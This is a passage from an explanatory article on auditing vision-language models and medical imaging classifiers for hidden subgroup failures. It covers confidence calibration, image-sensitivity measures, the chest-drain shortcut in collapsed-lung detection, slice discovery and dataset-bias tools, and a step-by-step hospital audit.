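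R = correct − (overall confidence − correct)² − (visual confidence − visual certainty)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's descriptions had no accuracy labels, so the researchers estimated visual certainty from two signals. The first was how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed when 80% of the image patches were hidden. The second was the model's confidence in each word when given the full image. Visual certainty is high if the description depends strongly on the image and the model's confidence in its words is high.

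Across 13 benchmarks, the ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 42.1 points to 9.8, compared with 16.7 for the best existing training method. Asking for two numbers made almost no difference by itself (16.4), so most of the improvement over that method came from the visual certainty estimate and from a stronger penalty for uncertain descriptions that led to wrong answers.

The trained model also did better on a no-image test. On mathematics questions without their images, its average confidence was 22%, down from 70% before training. With the images, its average confidence was 83%, down from 93%.

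Despite its low average ECE, the trained model did poorly on one subgroup, the academic questions of MMMU-Pro, where its ECE was 33.5 points, barely better than the best existing method's 34.0. The visual certainty estimate separated right image descriptions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, using Gemini 3 Pro's judgments of 1,500 descriptions as the standard. A model that confidently misreads an 8 as a 3 could still get a high visual certainty, because its description depends on the image and it is confident in every word.

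### Confidence that ignores the written reasoning

The model may produce the two numbers without judging the text that precedes them. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced parts of a model's written work and checked whether its confidence changed. For the trained 4B model, swapping in a different description of the image left the spread of possible confidence scores nearly unchanged in 82% to 90% of comparisons, up from about 40% before the training.

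They also blocked the model's access to its own text while it produced its confidence. If the model were judging that text, hiding all of it should have lowered its confidence. Confidence rose by an average of 1 to 2 points in the trained models but fell by 4 to 8 points in the untrained ones.

To test whether a mistake lowers a model's confidence, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that differed by one planted error, such as a wrong count, a faulty calculation or a wrong final answer. The trained models' confidence was only 5 to 7 points lower for the versions with the error, and the difference was smallest when the error was in the description of the image. The trained 4B model used phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in 57% of its responses, but its confidence didn't consistently fall after them.

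These results weaken the claim that visual confidence measures how accurate the model's description is. The model could still see the image and the question when its text was hidden, so it may have based its confidence on those. The confidence can still be useful, since the trained models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.77, calculated within each benchmark. The models may have done this by recognising which questions are hard, which would help the warehouse choose photographs to check but wouldn't reveal that the model had just misread a digit.

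*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that a confidence stated in words is more like a witness's report than a measurement, and that it should respond to reasons and contrary evidence as well as match accuracy. To test whether the confidence of the warehouse's model responds to evidence, an auditor can change one digit in the model's written description of a label and ask for its confidence again. If the stated confidence hardly changes, the warehouse shouldn't treat it as a check on that reading.

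### Sensitivity to changes in the image

Neither kind of confidence shows whether an answer depended on the image. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measures this for individual questions by blurring the region that matters and comparing the model's answer probabilities before and after:

sensitivity = Σ_a p(a) × log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here p(a) is the probability of answer *a* with the original image, and q(a) is its probability with the blurred one. In a yes/no question, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.93, the sensitivity is about 0.003. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the sensitivity is about 0.41. Zhang treats anything below 0.05 as insensitive.

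Across six open models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions fell below that limit. That doesn't mean the models ignored the images. In a test of one model, blurring the whole image left only about 6% of questions below the limit. The rest of the scene may be enough to answer a question, and the software may also blur the wrong region, which was a particular problem with charts.

The image encoders did register the blurring. On a set of 83 insensitive questions, linear probes could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the language model fails to use what the encoder provides. However, a probe that detects blur doesn't show that the encoder captured the detail needed to answer the question.

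Sensitivity is more useful for finding errors with some models and subjects than with others. On POPE's questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5% in the fifth of questions with the lowest sensitivity and 0% in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP, the relationship was reversed, with error rates of 15% in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest. Sensitivity did best on science questions with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, where its AUROC was 0.87, but that result comes from 46 questions. On mathematics questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.29, so low sensitivity tended to go with right answers.

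Answer probability alone detected errors best in 10 of 18 model-benchmark pairs. A combination of signals that included sensitivity was best in seven, and sensitivity alone was best in one. An auditor would therefore need labelled examples from each subgroup to decide whether to use sensitivity there.

### Confident errors that models share

Zhang gives six examples in which Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all answered wrongly, each with an answer probability above 0.99 and a sensitivity below 0.01. Their errors included denying that visible objects were present and getting colors wrong. The examples show that such errors occur, but not how often.

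Even a rule that sent every answer below 99% confidence to a person would miss all of these errors. Answer probability measures how strongly a model favours an answer over the alternatives. It can be just as high when the model relies on what such scenes usually contain as when it relies on the object in question.

Comparing models doesn't help either, because it finds only the errors on which they differ. If three models each misread 10% of 1,000 labels independently, they would all be wrong on about one label. But if 60 smudged labels mislead all three in the same way, the warehouse would see 60 unanimous wrong answers. On yes/no questions, models that are wrong always agree, since there is only one wrong answer.

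There is reason to expect models to share errors. Questions ranked in a similar order of sensitivity across Zhang's six models, with an average correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship. Zhang attributes this to encoders trained on images paired with captions. Another possible reason is that some scenes strongly suggest one answer, whatever the model.

Low sensitivity would flag all six examples, but also many correct answers. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 questions, about a quarter had a sensitivity below 0.01. Even in the least sensitive fifth of the POPE questions, nearly 90% of the answers were right. The warehouse could use sensitivity to choose which confident answers to check first, if the model returns answer probabilities.

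Finding these errors reliably requires information from outside the models. For each subgroup, people can label a random sample of the answers on which several models agree with high confidence. If 3% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about six errors. The auditor can also change the scene so that the right answer changes, for example by photographing a shelf with and without a fire extinguisher. If a model confidently gives the same answer for both photos, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if every other model agrees.

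## Medical imaging as a worked case

Much of the early research on hidden subgroup failures concerned medical images, because one diagnosis often covers cases that look different. "Lung cancer", for example, includes tumours at the centre of the lung and at its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who found the chest-drain failure, called the problem hidden stratification.

### The 2019 study

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggested four reasons why a model might do badly on a subgroup. The subgroup may be rare in the training data, its labels may often be wrong, its distinguishing features may be subtle, or it may lack a clue that usually accompanies the diagnosis. In the version of their paper published in 2020, they tested the first two on everyday images from CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrower ones. They trained their model using only the broad class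 labels. Removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training images lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on their broad class fell only from 69% to 65%. Adding random errors to the labels of mountain images lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%.

They then looked for weak subgroups in X-rays in three ways:

1. **Schema completion.** Experts list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. This misses any subgroup they don't think of.
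2. **Error auditing.** An expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This depends on the expert recognising it, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to notice.
3. **Algorithmic measurement.** Software clusters the images, and an expert inspects the clusters with many errors. This works only if the model's embeddings separate the subgroup from other images.

Schema completion revealed weak subgroups in two collections. A model for hip fractures had a sensitivity (the share of fractures it detected) of 98.1% across all 643 fractures, but 91.1% for fractures across the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures. Because the subtle group is so small, a plausible range for its figure is about 77% to 96%.

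The second collection, MURA, contains X-rays of bones and joints labelled only as normal or abnormal. The researchers measured how well the model's scores separated abnormal from normal images, using AUC (another name for AUROC). The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative disease as abnormal, so the model had probably learned to overlook it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this failure was unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

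CXR14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions but not for chest drains. During an error audit of the model's results on these images, a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled drains throughout the test set and found them in 80% of the collapsed lung cases. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if the image showed a drain and 60% of the time if it didn't. The patients without drains most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

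The model's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain, 0.77 for those without one and 0.87 overall. These figures are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91. The negative images or the labels probably differed between the calculations. An audit should report which negative images were used for each subgroup's AUC.

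For the third method, the researchers used the model's embeddings to cluster the images within each diagnosis. They kept one cluster with a high error rate and one with a low error rate, and checked whether the known subgroups were concentrated in either.

| Feature | Share of all cases | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain (CXR14) | 80% | 17% | 84% |
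| Metal hardware (MURA) | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| Degenerative disease (MURA) | 43% | 12% | 8% |

Clustering clearly separated many of the collapsed lungs without drains, but it wouldn't have found all of them. If the two clusters covered every case, the high-error one would hold only about 6% of all cases and a quarter of those without drains. On MURA, the two clusters had almost the same mix of cases. Most of the degenerative disease was probably in clusters that the selection rule discarded.

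Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) found no such weakness in a commercial model. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, they tested it on 2,557 chest X-ray studies that three specialist radiologists had checked. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure. No subgroup, including patients with and without chest drains, had an AUC below the overall figure by the study's limit of 0.05. The 2019 model would have failed this test, because its AUC for patients without drains was 0.10 below its overall AUC.

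### Finding groups without diagnoses

All three methods in the 2019 study need the correct diagnoses, which a hospital often doesn't have for the images it receives each day. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), removed the correct labels from Domino's formula, so it groups images only by their CLIP embeddings and the model's predictions. They tested this version on ResNet-50 classifiers, which choose between two diagnoses, not on VLMs.

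In the first test, researchers added bright lines and hospital tags to chest X-rays, placing both more often on images of diseased patients. They treated the lines as recorded information and the tags as hidden. Comparing images with and without lines did not reveal the larger gap caused by the tags, but comparing the discovered groups did.

The second test used 22,281 real X-rays and a classifier for enlarged hearts. Some discovered groups had accuracies below 60%, while most were around 90%. Grouping the images by the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other diseases, revealed no group that weak. The comparison somewhat favours the discovered groups because, for each image, the researchers averaged the accuracies of all the recorded groups it belonged to, which hides extremes. They averaged the discovered groups' accuracies only over repeated runs of the same method.

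On photographs of skin lesions, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which accuracy was only 5%. At most 17 of the roughly 700 errors could be missed cancers, so nearly all were false alarms. A group like this can arise simply because the method uses the model's predictions. If cancer is rare, most of the lesions that a model calls malignant will be benign, whatever they look like. The groups matched lesion color and size well, but an auditor would still need to compare this group with similar lesions that the model called benign.

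The method can form the groups without diagnoses, but measuring accuracy requires them. Bissoto and colleagues had diagnoses because they used public datasets rather than a working hospital's images.

### Using reports and metadata

Hospitals also hold radiologists' reports and technical data about each X-ray. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) tested whether these help Domino find weak groups. Only the audit was multimodal, since the audited models were ResNet-18 classifiers that took only images as input.

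The researchers planted a weakness in each of three classifiers. One learned to treat medical devices such as tubes as a sign that the lung had not collapsed. Another, for enlarged hearts, was trained on very few side-view X-rays of patients with the condition. The third was trained on frontal X-rays on which 30% of the positive labels were wrong. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 300 test images each time. The table gives the average share of a group's top ten images that belonged to the planted subgroup. The last row gives that subgroup's share of all errors, without any search.

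| Information used | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Report | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Technical data | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| No search | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Adding information didn't always help. Technical data worked best for side views because it records the direction of the X-ray, but it worked worst for wrong labels, where searching by image alone did no better than looking at all the errors. The scores are also optimistic, because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five groups in each run, and an auditor who doesn't know the weakness can't tell which group is best.

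The software explains a group by finding words that are more common in the text for the group's misclassified images than in the text for correctly classified images with the same diagnosis. It found "tube" and "line" for the devices and "lateral" for the side views. It found "portable" for the wrong labels, which helps only someone who knows that portable machines take frontal X-rays.

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, have a language model turn such clues into hypotheses. To find out why a classifier misses some collapsed lungs, the method works as follows:

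1. Software translates the classifier's own embeddings into a space shared with text.
2. It subtracts the average embedding of the missed cases from that of the detected cases.
3. It retrieves the 100 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of radiology reports, which can be about other patients.
4. GPT-4V reads the sentences and proposes features that the classifier may depend on, with several sentences describing each.
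5. Software collects the collapsed lungs that match each description least, and checks whether the classifier makes more errors on them than on collapsed lungs in general.

On chest X-rays from the collection used in the 2019 study, LADDER produced the hypothesis that the classifier depended on chest tubes. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER outperformed Domino and another discovery method across five datasets. They tested only image classifiers, and step 1 requires access to a model's internal embeddings, which rules out most commercial VLMs. Because the method looks for features whose absence is associated with errors, it could miss a failure caused by something present in the image, such as motion blur, unless the reports describe what a sharp image looks like.

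### Checking the data before training

G-AUDIT checks a dataset for misleading clues before anyone trains a model on it. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure two properties of each recorded attribute: utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and detectability, which is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

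Utility is based on mutual information:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose 200 of 2,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. Of those 200, 160 also show a drain, as do 40 of the other 1,800. Knowing whether an X-ray shows a drain reduces the average uncertainty about the diagnosis from 0.47 bits to 0.21 bits, so the utility is 0.26 bits. The published scores also include a correction for chance.

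To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate model to predict the attribute. This model could use the collapsed lung alone to predict that a patient has a drain, so when a disease affects the image, they train one predictor for each diagnosis.

They tested the method on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, as well as on medical notes and intensive-care records, but not on chest X-rays.

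| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's original height was detectable even after the researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions. The height probably indicates which camera or clinic produced the image. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark with similar utility, trained classifiers, and then reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis. AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, and the real attributes may do less harm.

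In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) report that an earlier version of the method reliably detected nearly invisible marks planted in medical images. But the method can only check recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues say that G-AUDIT would automatically detect shortcuts such as chest drains, but this is true only if the dataset lists them, and CXR14 did not. A utility of zero also doesn't mean that a model will be equally accurate for everyone. Skin color gave no information about the diagnosis in this dataset, but a model could still do badly on dark skin if it was trained on too few examples.

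A similar tool, AEquity, looks for bias in datasets. Researchers have used it to find and reduce bias in a chest X-ray collection, according to Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data*.

None of these experiments tested a VLM's answers, so they don't show how large the gaps between patient groups are in medical VLMs. An auditor has to measure those gaps directly.

### How rarely anyone checks

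Few published studies of commercial radiology AI allow readers to compare a product's performance across demographic groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for groups defined by age, sex, or race or ethnicity. Those studies covered 52 products, so the other 200 had no study that reported both. Only eight studies gave both figures by race or ethnicity. The review found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report subgroup performance, or that manufacturer funding made a difference.

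An overall score leaves a lot of room for a weak subgroup. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity a group could have:

lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of cases

One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. With that average, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. The product could also miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of cases and still have the same average. These are mathematical limits, not estimates of how the product performs.

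Reporting separate scores wouldn't always be enough, because many datasets are too small. For tuberculosis products with a sensitivity of 90%, the reviewers calculated that a dataset needs at least 139 infected patients of each sex. They judged that 14 of 21 datasets were probably too small. One study in which 10% of patients had tuberculosis needed 2,798 patients but had 1,232.

Even 139 cases of each sex are too few to compare sensitivity reliably. Each estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points, but if the true sensitivities were 90% for one sex and 80% for the other, a standard test would detect the difference only about 65% of the time.

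*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found the same gap in Japanese product documents, where none of the 20 approved products had performance reported by age, sex or ethnicity. The documents for three products reported differences between scanner manufacturers. One program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE equipment and 69% on Canon equipment.

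### One audit, step by step

Suppose a hospital is considering a VLM that answers "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" Its test set is the 2,000 X-rays from the example above. The VLM detects 152 of the 160 collapsed lungs with drains (95%) but only 22 of the 40 without them (55%). Nobody has recorded which X-rays show drains, so the hospital sees only the overall sensitivity of 87%.

1. **Check the data.** G-AUDIT could show that the scanner or the hospital site gives away the diagnosis. It would miss the drains, because the dataset has no such attribute. The auditor probably can't examine the VLM's training data, but a shortcut in the test set matters too, because it can make a model that relies on it look accurate.

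2. **Remove the images.** This would expose questions that the VLM can answer from the accompanying text, such as a patient history that mentions a collapsed lung. It would not expose the reliance on drains. They are part of the image, so a model that looks only for drains would still do much better with images than without them.

3. **Score the recorded groups.** The auditor compares sexes, age groups, ethnic groups, scanners and viewing angles. With 100 collapsed lungs for each sex, a true gap of 10 points would be statistically significant only slightly more than half the time. Recorded groups can also overlap with differences in the images. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a mammogram classifier was more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue, even after accounting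 for race, age and breast density. Race itself had no significant link to missed abnormalities.

4. **Label likely subgroups in advance.** If the radiologists' list includes drains, this step immediately reveals the gap between 95% and 55%. If they list only the size and position of the collapse, the gap stays hidden.

5. **Read the errors.** Of the 26 missed cases, 18 have no drain (69%), compared with 22 of the 174 detected cases (13%). A radiologist who looked at both sets would probably notice. A subgroup with only three cases could easily escape attention.

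6. **Search automatically.** Clustering might gather some of the cases without drains, as it did in 2019, or it might group the images by something irrelevant. Reports offer another clue, but the direction of the comparison matters. The framework from Liu and colleagues looks for words that are more common among errors, while here "tube" would be more common among correct answers. LADDER looks in the right direction but needs the VLM's embeddings. With a closed model, the auditor can simply compare the words both ways.

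7. **Confirm the failure.** The estimate of 55% comes from 40 cases, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 69%. If the VLM detected 110 of 200 new cases without drains, the interval would narrow to 48% to 62%. The auditor should compare them with collapses of similar size that do have drains, since small collapses are harder to see and may be less likely to need one.

8. **Find the cause.** The auditor can collect X-rays in which the lung has expanded again but the drain is still in place. If the VLM often reports a collapse in these, it is probably relying on the drain. For missed cases, a close-up of the lung's edge would help show whether the VLM could not see the collapse or did not recognise it. Neither test would reveal other weak subgroups.

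9. **Check the confidence.** The auditor calculates calibration separately for cases without drains. If the VLM is as confident about the 18 it missed as about the cases it detected, sending only low-confidence answers to a radiologist won't protect these patients. A fluent written explanation is no substitute, as the results from Kale and Bajwa showed.

10. **Monitor the model in use.** In an emergency department where only 10% of patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, the VLM's sensitivity would fall from 87% to 59%. Grouping new images without diagnoses, as Bissoto and colleagues do, could show that the mix of patients has changed, but not how many collapses the VLM misses. If 10% of patients have a collapsed lung, 50 random X-rays from each of 15 groups would take 750 expert readings and include only about five collapses per group. The hospital would learn more by also checking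 the VLM's answers for patients whose collapsed lungs doctors later confirmed.
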